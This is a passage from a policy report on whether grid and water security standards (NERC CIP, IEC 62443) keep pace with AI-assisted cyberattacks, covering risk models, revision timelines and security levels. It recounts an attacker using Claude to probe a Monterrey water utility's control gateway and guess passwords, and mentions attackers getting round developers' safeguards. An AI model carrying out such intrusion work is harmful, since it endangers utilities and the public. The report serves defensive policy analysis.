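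Their main indicator is The Last Ones, AISI's corporate range, which they chose because it tests a whole sequence of steps. The model starts inside a network that nobody is defending, so a completion rate of 60% can at best approximate the chance of completing the steps after entry, and it probably overstates even that chance for a well-defended company.

The range also doesn't help much with utilities. Anterola and colleagues compared it with the SaferAI scenarios and found a close match for ransomware but none for the state-level scenarios, which involve different attackers and targets. Cooling Tower would be a more natural indicator for sabotage, but it isn't among the six indicators they considered.

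*AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) does cover OT. It uses a network layout rebuilt from public reports to reconstruct the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the first documented cyberattack on OT to cause a large blackout. It uses an attack graph, which maps the routes an intruder could take through a particular network, to estimate the attack's impact, test the effect of neutralizing vulnerabilities, and rank the possible defenses.

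Murray and colleagues considered modeling a specific network but decided against it. They argued that one network can't represent a whole class of targets, that data at that level are scarce, and that experts would have to supply too many estimates. The first objection matters less for a utility modeling its own network, so attack graphs seem better suited to individual operators and the broader step models to sector bodies. Reconstructing a known attack is a reasonable check on whether a graph is realistic, but it can't show how often such attacks will happen.

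Both approaches can also miss damage that spreads from one infrastructure to another. A blackout that closes a water plant does more damage than the loss of electricity alone, and the loss per successful attack has to include that somehow. Thapa and colleagues treat this spread as a separate dimension of risk, but they describe how it happens without assigning probabilities.

### Objections and the modelers' replies

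Baseline data are sparse even for ransomware, one of the best-documented crimes. Murray and colleagues arrived at ten gangs by assuming 700 ransomware crews worldwide and counting 200 of them as skilled ten-person groups. They then multiplied by the shares that attack firms of this size (40%), both steal and encrypt data (40%), and get in by exploiting vulnerabilities (29%). Their interval runs from 1 gang to 40. For attempts per gang, they had three estimates, 150, 350 and 400, and chose 200. Totals for all cybercrime are no more certain. Anterola and colleagues start from $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

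The SaferAI team replies that wide intervals and expert review partly make up for poor data, and that published numbers let critics point to the exact input they dispute. This reply is good for ransomware but weaker for attacks that have hardly ever happened. If the baseline has no amateurs attacking control systems, multiplying zero attempts by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues accept that such cases need a different method. This gap is serious for infrastructure because new kinds of attacker are what a standards committee is worried about.

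The experts disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI got stronger. Some expected AI to bring in new ransomware gangs. Others said the real barrier was being accepted by a criminal network, since one network had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. The researchers would prefer controlled uplift trials where possible, but nobody can run a realistic one with state hackers, and a trial can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. They also point out that the nuclear industry has long relied on expert judgment for rare events.

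Benchmarks go out of date faster than the risk models built on them. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as saturated. They considered The Last Ones unsaturated because the best average they had was 22 of 32 steps, but the strongest US models had already passed that figure in NIST's report of the same month. The SaferAI method allows estimates beyond current scores, but only up to the hardest task in the benchmark. Beyond that, someone has to choose a harder test and question the experts again, which takes weeks or months.

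The SaferAI models also follow a single route, while real attackers can switch methods. If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a vulnerability works 40% (invented figures again), an attacker who can try both gets in 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% of the time. Patching every vulnerability would still leave a 30% chance of success. Murray and colleagues agree that their models need constant updating. They left out new defenses because they think attackers tend to adopt AI sooner. They also left out developers' safeguards, which they say determined attackers can often get around. They say later versions could add both.

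### What a sector body could use now

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they think the models can already help rank risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, lists the outputs that the method could offer decision-makers: intervals for annual damage, the bottleneck steps in an attack, and evidence for setting thresholds. The bottleneck steps are probably the most useful to a sector body at present, because many security requirements act on a particular step. For each step, a table could list the estimated probability before and after a new test result, the range of expert opinion, and the requirement meant to stop the attacker there.

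A sector body could improve on the published estimates by putting the same questions to its own control engineers, who have knowledge of breakers and protection systems that general hacking benchmarks don't capture. It should also ask for the probability that losses exceed an intolerable amount. An average loss of $10 million a year could mean a $10 million incident every year or a $1 billion disaster once a century, and a regulator would treat these very differently.

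Multiplying the probabilities also helps in choosing between requirements. In the invented water example, AI raised the chance of success at the controller step from 5% to 25%, which brought the expected loss to $10 million. Replacing the old controllers might halve that chance and cut the expected loss to $5 million. A second login check that halved the chance of getting in would save the same amount, probably sooner and for far less money. Although the hardest step limits how much AI can add to the risk, defenders can reduce the risk at whichever step is cheapest to fix.

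## How the North American grid security rules are revised

In the invented water example, a second login check saved as much money as new controllers and would probably have been cheaper. In January 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the security rules for the continent's power grid, recommended a similar check for remote access to smaller grid facilities. Six months later, a team had only begun work on the formal request needed to start drafting such a rule. That pace is normal for NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, but in the same year the industry voted to approve new NERC rules for data centers three months after a regulator ordered them.

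### Who writes the standards and who approves them

Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The section allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organization to develop mandatory reliability standards. FERC certified NERC, a nonprofit, in 2006. About 1,673 organizations in the United States must comply with the CIP standards, which NERC and six regional bodies enforce.

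FERC can approve a standard that NERC proposes, send it back, or order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject. It cannot write the text itself, and the law requires it to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise.

A dispute over exceptions shows how this division of labor works. Some old grid equipment cannot meet certain CIP requirements, so operators have had to apply for an exception and propose another form of protection. NERC wanted to let operators decide when a system could not meet a requirement and choose an equally effective substitute. In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) objected that operators would not have to report these decisions. It approved the standards but ordered NERC to write criteria for the exception, require operators to report its use, and send FERC a yearly summary. FERC let NERC choose whether to do this in the standards, in its rules of procedure or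 in guidance.

A FERC commissioner alarmed by an AI test result could therefore push for an order directing NERC to address AI-assisted attacks. NERC and the industry would still decide what the order required at a substation.

### The ordinary route

A new or revised standard normally goes through six stages:

1. Someone submits a standard authorization request, which describes the problem and the scope of the change. Anyone can submit one, and NERC's Standards Committee decides whether to accept it.
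2. The committee appoints a drafting team, mostly engineers and compliance specialists from the industry.
3. NERC posts the draft for comment, usually for 45 days, and registered industry members vote during the last ten. At least three-quarters of them must take part, and two-thirds must approve, with votes weighted by type of member. If the draft fails, the team revises it and NERC holds another ballot. A draft that passes goes to a final ballot.
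4. NERC's board adopts the standard.
5. NERC files it with FERC, which usually publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues an order.
6. Operators get an implementation period, often two years or more, before they must comply.

Many of the voters work for companies that will have to follow the standard. They know what will break if a rule is badly designed, which matters for equipment that operators cannot simply switch off for an update. They also have a reason to vote against expensive requirements, and a failed vote can delay the standard by months.

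None of these stages requires anyone to check whether the threat has changed since the request was made. A drafting team can therefore spend two years working from a description of attackers that has become outdated.

### Two revisions dated

FERC approved two sets of CIP changes on March 19, 2026. One allows virtualization, in which several software versions of a computer share the same physical hardware. The other, CIP-003-11, strengthens protection for the grid's less critical computer systems.

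| Stage | Virtualization standards | CIP-003-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | NERC project numbered 2016-02 | NERC review published October 2022 |
| Filed with FERC | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| FERC proposed approval | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| FERC approved | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Operators must comply | July 2028 | July 2028, if operators get 24 months |

The virtualization changes took about eight years to reach FERC, judging by the year in the project's number. FERC then took 20 months to act on them, during which NERC filed corrections and further justification. Compliance begins on July 1, 2028, about twelve years after the project began. That date is the first day of the first calendar quarter starting at least 24 months after the order took effect on May 26, 2026.

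The project was meant to let utilities use newer technology that the old wording did not fit. It did not start with evidence that attackers had changed, so these twelve years are not a revision lag in the strict sense. FERC expects the newer technology to bring security benefits, though, so the delay still set defenders back. Utilities can adopt the new standards early by notifying their regional body.

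CIP-003-11 comes closer to responding to a threat. NERC rates grid computer systems as high, medium or low impact. Most are low impact and face far fewer requirements. In a 2022 review, NERC warned that an attacker who hit many low-impact sites at once could do much more damage than their individual ratings suggest. The new standard requires operators to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic going in or out.

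In Order No. 918, FERC (2026) approved the implementation plan for CIP-003-11 but did not state the compliance date. The date would be July 2028 if the implementation period is 24 months, as it was for the virtualization revisions, or July 2029 if it is 36 months. The lag from the review to compliance is therefore probably six or seven years. Cost alone hardly explains this lag, since FERC estimated about $34,000 for each of the 406 small organizations affected.

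AI may worsen the threat that CIP-003-11 addresses, a coordinated attack on many sites. Such an attack used to need many skilled people working at once, but an attacker can now run many copies of an AI agent instead. AISI puts the cost of a run on its corporate range at about $85, so a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500. The standard's controls would help against such an attacker, but NERC designed them without considering how cheap the attempts might become.

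Two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that CIP-003-11 did not go far enough. Haddad objected that it required operators to detect intruders but added no requirements to respond, and wanted faster implementation. Ravnitzky wanted network segmentation and mandatory response times. FERC declined to make its approval conditional on any of these changes. It noted that operators of low-impact systems must already have incident response plans, and left further work on response to NERC.

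FERC had also asked whether it should order NERC to study how threats to low-impact systems had changed since 2022. Haddad argued that threat assessments go out of date quickly and that "periodic re-evaluation of threat models must become standard practice". Ravnitzky proposed a paper tracing plausible attacks from a low-impact system to their effects on the grid. NERC and the industry's trade associations replied that a study would duplicate work already under way, above all NERC's new roadmap for the CIP standards. FERC agreed and ordered no study. Updating the standards to reflect new evidence about attackers' abilities therefore depended largely on the roadmap.

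### What a faster attacker does to the patching rule

CIP-007, the standard on securing individual systems, sets the grid's patching deadlines. At least once every 35 days, an operator must check which newly released security patches apply to its equipment. Within 35 days of finishing that check, it must install each applicable patch or write a dated plan to reduce the risk in another way. These deadlines cover high- and medium-impact systems.

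If a vendor releases a patch just after one of these checks, the operator can take about 70 days to install it and still comply. With a plan, the operator can leave the flaw unpatched for longer. AssurX (2026), a compliance software vendor, contrasts this cycle with the speed of attacks. It reports that speakers at an industry workshop, citing the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said attackers began exploiting a flaw on average less than five days after its disclosure, compared with 15 days in earlier guidance.

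The figure is secondhand, but it helps show how faster attacks change the exposure the rule allows. Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw and releases the patch on the same day, and the operator takes the full 70 days. If attackers need 15 days to build an exploit, the system is exposed for 55 days. If they need five days, it is exposed for 65, and if they need one, for 69. Cutting the attackers' time from 15 days to one therefore adds only 14 days to the 55 days of exposure the rule already allowed.

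A change in who can build the exploit probably matters more than these extra days. Few groups have had the skill to turn a fresh patch into a working attack on grid software, so many flaws presumably went unused during the 70 days. If an AI model can do that work, more groups will be able to exploit flaws in the same window. The number of patches also strains utilities. WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a public note from the water sector's information-sharing center, reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Utilities use some of this software, and their staff have to assess each patch that applies.

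But shortening the deadlines is not an obvious remedy, because a faulty patch can crash a control server and some equipment can be updated only during a planned outage. The three-day deadline in the federal patching rule of June 2026 would be hard to meet in many substations. Cutting off remote access to a vulnerable system until staff can patch it may often be safer. The virtualization package includes a new version of CIP-007, but none of the main changes FERC describes in it concerns how quickly operators must patch.

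Low-impact systems have no comparable patching deadline. NERC acknowledges that most of the grid's OT is low impact or falls below the standards' thresholds altogether, so the patching rule leaves out much of the grid, no matter how fast attackers become.

### How the CIP Roadmap weighs risks

The *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (NERC, 2026), published in January 2026, assesses whether the CIP standards still protect against new risks. NERC staff began with 34 risks, each with a short description and a hypothetical attack, and in July 2025 asked the industry to rank them. NERC then cut the list to 22 and scored each risk for likelihood, impact and the strength of existing protection.

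NERC's staff drew on NERC's own alerts and studies, threat reports from its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), CISA's public advisories, FERC orders, a 2025 report on reliability risks, and technical papers from industry and government. The roadmap cites no AI evaluations, although several of these sources could have included one. An evaluation report from AISI or NIST would count as a government technical paper, and CISA or E-ISAC could have summarized one for utilities.

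NERC had told FERC that the roadmap would test the standards against emerging risks, including artificial intelligence. AI appears among the 22 risks only as a target. In that risk, ranked 21st, an attacker corrupts the data behind a utility's AI tool, which then adjusts equipment wrongly. The list has no entry for an attacker who uses AI, although AI could make several of the listed attacks easier, such as phishing and ransomware.

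#### The likelihood score

NERC averaged four criteria to get a risk's likelihood, each scored from 1 to 5 and all weighted equally:

- Historical precedent measures how often similar attacks have happened. A risk that is "speculative or highly novel" gets 1.
- Known techniques measures whether real attackers use the methods involved. Methods that are "hypothetical or academic" get 1.
- Ease of compromise measures the skill and access an attacker needs. An easy route that requires minimal skill gets 5.
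- Exposure measures how much of the system an attacker can reach from outside.

A cyber range result directly affects the score for ease of compromise, because it can show that an attacker no longer needs much skill. It doesn't affect the score for historical precedent, and it has little effect on the score for known techniques as long as no real attacker has used the method. The invented scores below illustrate this for a complicated control system attack that nobody has yet carried out.

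| Evidence | Precedent | Known techniques | Ease | Exposure | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test and no attack | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 |
| An AI agent completes the attack in tests | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Attackers do it once to a utility, with serious effects | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |

The test raises the likelihood by 0.75 points, while a single serious attack raises it by 1.5. A risk with no precedent and no known techniques could not score above 3, even if the attack were as easy as possible and the system fully exposed. Eighteen of NERC's 22 risks scored above 3.

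Rewarding precedent makes sense because people can imagine far more attacks than will ever happen, and a utility with a limited budget should deal with the common ones. But precedent is a poor guide when attackers' abilities change quickly, and the grid produces few precedents. In 2025, NERC received only one report of a qualifying incident under its incident reporting standard, according to RTO Insider (2026).

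NERC could instead treat AI as something that makes familiar attacks easier, which seems the better approach. Real attackers have so far mostly used AI with known methods, so precedent and known techniques would already score high. But NERC's scale would then leave little room for scores to rise. Phishing already had a likelihood of 4.75 out of 5, and ransomware 4.25. If AI made successful phishing ten times as common, its likelihood score could rise by only a quarter of a point. A score in attempts or losses per year, like those SaferAI estimates, would not have this ceiling.

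NERC advises readers to treat these scores as rough categories of high, medium and low risk, and notes that data were often missing, especially for rare or novel events.

#### The survey

NERC received 88 responses to its survey. In *CIP Roadmap*, a July 2026 presentation, NERC manager Buchanan (2026) reported that 43 of the responses showed fatigue with the number of risks, and that the rankings were tightly bunched. NERC thought the survey results closely matched its own priorities. The match was good for the highest-ranked risks but poor for several that involve access from outside.

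| Risk | NERC's rank | Industry's rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through public telecommunications | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| Remote access by unregistered outside firms | 9 | 21 | 17 |
| Network attacks such as flooding a site with traffic | 19 | 5 | 15 |

Remote access by unregistered outside firms dropped eight places in the ranking once the industry's view was counted. NERC describes these firms as companies that remotely monitor, maintain or control generators, often without multi-factor authentication (a second login check). An AI agent good at working through networks would benefit from this kind of entry point. The survey took place before the 2026 AI results, so it could not have reflected them.

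#### Regulatory lag and progress by July 2026

"Regulatory lag" was one of the 34 risks and remained on the list when it was shortened to 22. NERC defined it as the risk that slow regulation discourages utilities from adopting better security technology. In its hypothetical example, a utility cancels a cloud security product while waiting for guidance on the CIP standards, and an intruder then stays hidden in a large company's network for more than 200 days. The risk ranked 20th in the survey and last in NERC's ranking, with a likelihood of 1.5.

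That low score seems inconsistent with the rest of the roadmap. In its summary, NERC concluded that the sector's operating environment had changed faster than the scope of the standards and the pace of their revision. The rules also lagged behind the technology for about a decade during the virtualization project. However, the definition covers only delays in adopting defenses, and NERC did not ask the industry how likely attackers were to improve faster than the rules.

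NERC made three near-term recommendations for the standards: require multi-factor authentication for interactive remote access to low-impact systems, study encryption for data that utilities send over public networks, and give higher priority to a project on cloud services. It left patching and other basic controls for low-impact systems to an "intermediate term" and set no dates for either set of measures.

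By July 2026, work had begun on all three near-term items. Buchanan reported that NERC had called for volunteers for the authentication team in March and that the team first met on May 8. The encryption study had started in June, and the cloud project was taking informal comments until August 21. NERC planned to start the intermediate-term work in the third quarter. NERC had called authentication one of the most "impactful and immediately actionable safeguards", but work on it was still at the first of the six stages.

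Leaving out AI evaluations seems to have done little harm to the choice of measures, since multi-factor authentication and encryption help whether or not attackers use AI. The evaluations matter more for the order and timing of the measures. A committee that took the 2026 results seriously might not have put patching in the later group, and would have had a stronger case for fixed dates.

### The rules for data centers

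NERC was responding much faster to another problem while the authentication team was getting started. Large data centers protect their computers by switching to their own generators when grid voltage dips. If many switch at once, supply on the grid suddenly far exceeds demand, which disturbs voltage and frequency over a wide area. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts to disconnect from the grid almost at once.

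NERC issued an alert about large loads in September 2025 and a more serious one in May 2026. It developed the May alert after data centers abruptly went offline in Virginia and Texas (Marshall, *AI Boom Sparks Rare Warning Of ‘Significant Risks’ To Grid*, 2026). In July, FERC directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centers and other computational loads (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). By October 15, the draft rules had passed their final ballot. They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

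The data-center rules took about four months from order to filing, while CIP-003-11 took 26 months from NERC's review to filing. This comparison slightly overstates how quickly the data-center rules were developed, because NERC had been studying the problem since at least the 2024 incident and had probably done much of the technical work before the order. FERC still has to approve the rules, and data centers will need time to comply. Even so, 28 months from that incident to a filed standard is quick for NERC.

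#### The powers that made it possible

Alerts let NERC act without a ballot. A Level 1 alert only informs the industry. A Level 2 alert recommends specific actions, and a Level 3 alert, which NERC's board must approve, names actions that NERC considers essential. Recipients must report back on Level 2 and Level 3 alerts. Alerts are not enforceable the way standards are, so a company can skip a recommended action, and say so in its report, without breaking a CIP requirement. NERC can still learn from the reports how widespread a problem is, which helps it justify a standard later.

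An order from FERC requires NERC to produce a new or revised standard by a deadline. NERC's Standards Committee can then shorten comment periods or waive other steps to meet that deadline. If the industry votes the draft down, section 321 of NERC's rules of procedure lets NERC's board call another vote with a lower threshold. If that vote also fails, the board can have a new draft prepared and adopt it without the industry's approval. The board invoked this power in August 2024 for a standard on how solar farms, wind farms and batteries behave during grid disturbances. Because the board can overrule them, voters have a reason to improve a draft instead of blocking it.

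The board can use section 321 only for standards that respond to a FERC directive. If NERC starts a standard on its own initiative, such as one for multi-factor authentication, the industry's vote still decides whether it passes. Evidence about AI-assisted attacks would therefore change the standards fastest if it persuaded FERC to issue a directive.

NERC has also been looking for ways to speed up the ordinary process, and in 2025 it set up a task force to modernize how it develops standards. But faster drafting and voting would still leave a long wait. Even if CIP-003-11 had been ready to file on the day NERC published its 2022 review, FERC's review and a 24-month implementation period would have taken about three and a half years.

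#### Why disturbances persuaded people

Grid operators recorded the data-center disturbances on their own instruments, in familiar units. They did not need to estimate how many attackers would try or judge whether a test network resembled a real one. They could also predict how the problem would grow, because data centers were applying to connect at known locations and sizes. Marshall quotes a draft of the May alert in which NERC warned that computational loads "could increase exponentially in the next four years".

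More evidence came after FERC's order. On July 22, a routine disturbance caused nearly 3,900 megawatts of data centers to switch to their own generators, the largest such transfer in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states. PJM (2026) reported effects on frequency and power flows across the entire Eastern Interconnection, the linked grid that covers most of the eastern half of the continent. The event may have helped the vote in October.

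One of the 22 risks in the CIP Roadmap closely parallels this problem: attackers could deliberately manipulate large loads, for example by breaking into a data center's cooling or building controls and forcing it to drop off the grid. NERC gave this risk a likelihood of 2.5, ranked it 19th, and recommended continued monitoring. The sudden loss of a data center can disturb the grid in much the same way whether the cause is an accident or an attack. Accidental losses had happened repeatedly, and within months of the roadmap they led FERC to order mandatory standards.

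Physical tests have sometimes persuaded the sector to act without an incident. In the 2007 Aurora experiment, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its breakers at the wrong moments. NERC warned utilities that year and issued a further alert in 2010. Because the test used real equipment, engineers could see from the damage what the same commands might do elsewhere. A completed run on Cooling Tower is evidence of the attacker's skill, but it does not establish how an attack would affect a particular utility's equipment. An evaluation that used real relays and breakers would probably persuade a drafting team more than a higher score on a simulated plant would.

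### Citations of AI evaluations in 2026

As of early December 2026, no known public document from NERC, E-ISAC or FERC cited an AI capability evaluation. The roadmap, Order No. 918 and NERC's July progress presentation contain no such citation. One may exist elsewhere, particularly in material that E-ISAC sends only to its members.

Timing explains part of this, because NERC published the roadmap in January and FERC issued its orders on March 19, both before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Some evidence was already available to NERC's staff, since AISI's eight-month doubling estimate dated from November 2025, but it was less striking than the results that followed.

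WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center, published a note on Mythos Preview on April 16, nine days after the announcement. It described the model as changing the speed and scale of known threats without creating a new class of attack. The note imposed no requirement on any water company, but it informed the people who run the plants about the new model's abilities.

E-ISAC could do the same for utilities, and may have done so in private. Its chief executive described it to a House subcommittee as a division of NERC that shares information voluntarily and separately from NERC's enforcement work (Ball, 2025). This separation encourages companies to report weaknesses without fear of a penalty, but it also means that a warning from E-ISAC does not by itself start work on a standard. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, an AI-based clearinghouse for threat information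 (S&P Global, 2026), which may give utilities another source of warnings.

FERC's staff did discuss AI in their 2026 report on CIP audits, but as something utilities install. According to *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, the auditors found that some AI tools had capabilities that utilities had not assessed when reviewing the tools.

The next obvious chance to use an evaluation is another review like the roadmap. NERC considers such reviews "periodically necessary", but the roadmap contains no date for the next one.

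## IEC 62443 and its four grades of attacker

NERC CIP gives utilities a common set of requirements, so new evidence about attackers changes what utilities must do only when NERC revises the text. IEC 62443, the series of standards for industrial control systems, lets each operator decide which of four grades of attacker each part of a plant must withstand. An operator who thinks AI has made criminals more capable can raise that grade within weeks, but a committee has to change the descriptions of the attackers, which usually takes many years.

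The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional society, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in Geneva both publish the series. The technical content is identical, as ISASecure's *Quick Start Guide* notes. Four parts matter here:

- Part 2-1 covers the operator's security program, including how the operator maintains and improves it.
- Part 3-2 covers risk assessment.
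- Part 3-3 lists requirements for a whole control system, grouped by security level.
- Part 4-2 does the same for components such as controllers, sensors and network devices.

### Zones, levels and attackers

Under part 3-2 of IEC 62443, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), an operator divides a control system into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the connections between them). The operator then assesses the risk to each zone and conduit and gives it a target security level (SL) from 1 to 4.

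| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

These descriptions appear in a draft amendment to part 4-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019). The European standards body CENELEC circulated the draft in March 2026. *Security Lifecycles*, from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that ISA runs, grades attackers the same way.

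The attackers at SL 3 and SL 4 have the same means and skills and differ only in resources and motivation. SL 2 and SL 3 attackers differ partly in their knowledge of control systems, so a model that makes this knowledge easy to get matters most at the boundary between those two levels.

Engineers use the same four numbers for three things. The target level is what a zone needs, the capability level is what a product or system can provide when configured properly, and the achieved level is what the installed system actually provides. A controller that supports individual accounts might have a capability level of 2, but if six people share one password, the achieved level is lower. The target level comes from part 3-2, and the operator then looks for systems with a matching capability level under part 3-3 (ISA, 2020).

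### A pump station whose attackers have changed

The invented water company has a pump station that lifts drinking water to a hillside district. Controllers run the pumps and valves, and the maintenance contractor connects to the controllers over the internet. Operating the pumps and valves in the wrong order can burst the water main. Some years ago the company set the zone's target at SL 2. Its engineer reasoned that ordinary criminals might get in but wouldn't know which command moved which valve, and that well-funded specialists would have more valuable systems to attack.

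Real events in 2026 gave engineers in this position a reason to reconsider. In August, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that can read and change the memory of Siemens industrial controllers. The scripts use a public software library and are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The five US agencies judged that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such attack tools, and named water among the most targeted sectors. They thought the attackers were probably exploring and preparing, and reported no sabotage. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) relayed the warning to water companies the next day.

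An earlier, better-documented intrusion suggests a more modest threat. In January 2026 an attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. According to *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of OT. Claude recognized one server as a gateway to the control systems without being told to look for one, read the vendor's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems. The firm concluded that current models make OT easier for intruders to find but bring no new OT-specific capabilities.

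The two cases are good evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers find industrial controllers and write tools to communicate with them, but weak evidence that it helps them damage a particular process. A model has completed Cooling Tower, AISI's plant simulation, but that is only one scenario. The engineer could reasonably assume that criminals have some knowledge of control systems, though perhaps not a specialist's.

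Part 3-2 then takes the company through roughly these steps, with invented scores:

1. The engineer updates the list of threats. Each entry describes the attacker, the attacker's capability, the likely route in, and the equipment at risk. For criminals who come in through the contractor's connection, the engineer changes the skills from generic to specific to control systems.
2. The engineer checks the vulnerabilities and the worst consequence. Neither has changed, and a burst main still scores 4 out of 5.
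3. The engineer scores the likelihood again, taking existing protections into account. It rises from 2 to 3 out of 5, so the risk, likelihood times consequence, rises from 8 to 12. The company tolerates no more than 8.
4. The engineer sets a new target level.
5. The engineer compares existing protections with the new target and proposes measures that would bring the likelihood back to 2.
6. The managers responsible for the station approve the result and the spending.

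#### Does the target become SL 3?

Part 3-2 doesn't prescribe one way of choosing the target in step 4. If the company uses the risk score, SL 2 is no longer enough, so the target must be at least SL 3. If it uses the descriptions of attackers, the target is unclear, because the criminal now has the skills and arguably the sophisticated means of an SL 3 attacker, but still has the resources and motivation of an SL 2 attacker.

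SL 3 seems the better choice for this station. The company chose SL 2 because criminals lacked specialist knowledge, and that reason has weakened. The damage from a burst main also doesn't depend on how much the attacker spent.

A target can have a separate value for each of the series' seven groups of requirements, so the whole zone doesn't have to move to SL 3. The company could choose SL 3 for logins, system integrity and data flow, and keep SL 2 for confidentiality, since the station holds few secrets. Several of the additions in part 3-3 would help here.

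| Subject | At SL 2 | Added at SL 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human users | Authenticate every user | A second login check when users connect through an untrusted network |
| Software and devices | Authenticate them | A unique identity for each |
| Accounts | Manage accounts | Manage them through one unified system |
| Messages between machines | Protect against alteration | Protect with cryptography |
| Zone boundary | Block traffic by default | Be able to cut off all traffic across the boundary |

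The first three additions appear in the table of requirements in O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard*. The second login check is probably the most valuable. In Monterrey, it would have kept the attacker out even if one of Claude's guesses had been right, as long as the utility treated its office network as untrusted. Only SL 4 requires a second check on every network, including internal ones.

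The station's old controllers probably can't meet all of this themselves. The company could put a gateway in front of them to perform the second check, since the series allows other equipment to make up for what a component lacks. Replacing the controllers may be difficult. *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) still recommended that manufacturers aim for at least SL 2, which suggests that SL 3 controllers were not yet common. The company could also remove the contractor's permanent internet connection if the contractor doesn't need it. That would close the most likely route and might bring the risk back to 8 without any SL 3 equipment.

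#### Why the company doesn't have to wait

None of this requires a change to IEC 62443. The series doesn't assign a level to pump stations, so ISA and IEC don't have to approve a new one. Part 3-2 also encourages operators to use threat intelligence from governments and sector bodies, so the engineer can include an AI evaluation in the assessment as soon as they learn of it. The company could finish the paperwork in weeks and install the second login check within months. In the earlier example, a binding rule for much the same measure took three years to reach the company.

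The same freedom lets an operator that doesn't want to pay for SL 3 leave an old assessment unrevised until a regulator, customer or insurer asks for it. IEC doesn't certify compliance itself. *Effective ICS Cybersecurity Using the IEC 62443 Standard* (2020), from the security training organization SANS, had already urged operators to keep realigning their levels as threats change. Part 2-1 requires continual improvement of the security program, but a company with one security engineer may take that to mean a review every few years.

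### Where the definitions no longer fit

The pump station's engineer had to choose between two readings of the same table because the four attributes in it rise together. Real attackers used to generally fit that pattern. Control system expertise was rare and expensive, so an attacker who had it usually also had money and a strong motive. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a manufacturer's guide, describes the SL 2 attacker as an isolated individual with generic skills. An isolated individual with a good AI model may no longer fit that description, but does not fit SL 3 either.

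The definitions can reasonably be read to cover this case. Ready-made attack tools have always let criminals do more than their own skills would allow, and engineers can count AI as part of an attacker's means. An engineer who reads the standard this way will probably reach a sensible target. But another engineer at a similar station can point to the criminal's low resources and stay at SL 2, and an auditor would have difficulty showing that either had misread the standard.

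A company also can't change which requirements the standard assigns to each level. The committee decided which protections belong at SL 2 by considering what an attacker with generic skills could do. If such attackers can now move through internal networks with an AI agent's help, the SL 4 requirement for a second login check on every network may belong at SL 3 or even SL 2. An operator can add that protection to its own plant, but manufacturers will keep designing SL 2 products to the published requirements.

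CENELEC's 2026 draft amendment refers only to reducing risk, where the older definitions referred to protection against each attacker. It redefines a security level as a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". This is more accurate, since no set of controls stops every attacker of a given grade. But the four attributes still rise together, and the definitions still don't explain how to grade an attacker who is strong in one attribute and weak in another.

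It might be enough for the committee to state that an attacker's skills include those that available tools supply, and that the strongest attribute relevant to an attack decides the level. This would favor caution, and some operators would object to the cost. A larger change would grade attackers by what they can do, such as changing a controller's program without detection, and drop skills and resources from the definitions. Test results would then be easier to compare with the levels, because a cyber range measures what an attacker does, not how rich or determined the attacker is.

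### How ISA and IEC revise a part

ISA99, the ISA committee responsible for the series, does most of the drafting, while IEC reviews and adopts the text in parallel, according to ISA. IEC assigns this work to technical committee 65, which covers industrial automation, and its security group, Working Group 10. The group has 185 experts, according to *Extract from Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, a slide deck by the technical committee's secretary (Belliardi, 2026).

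A full revision normally passes through these IEC stages:

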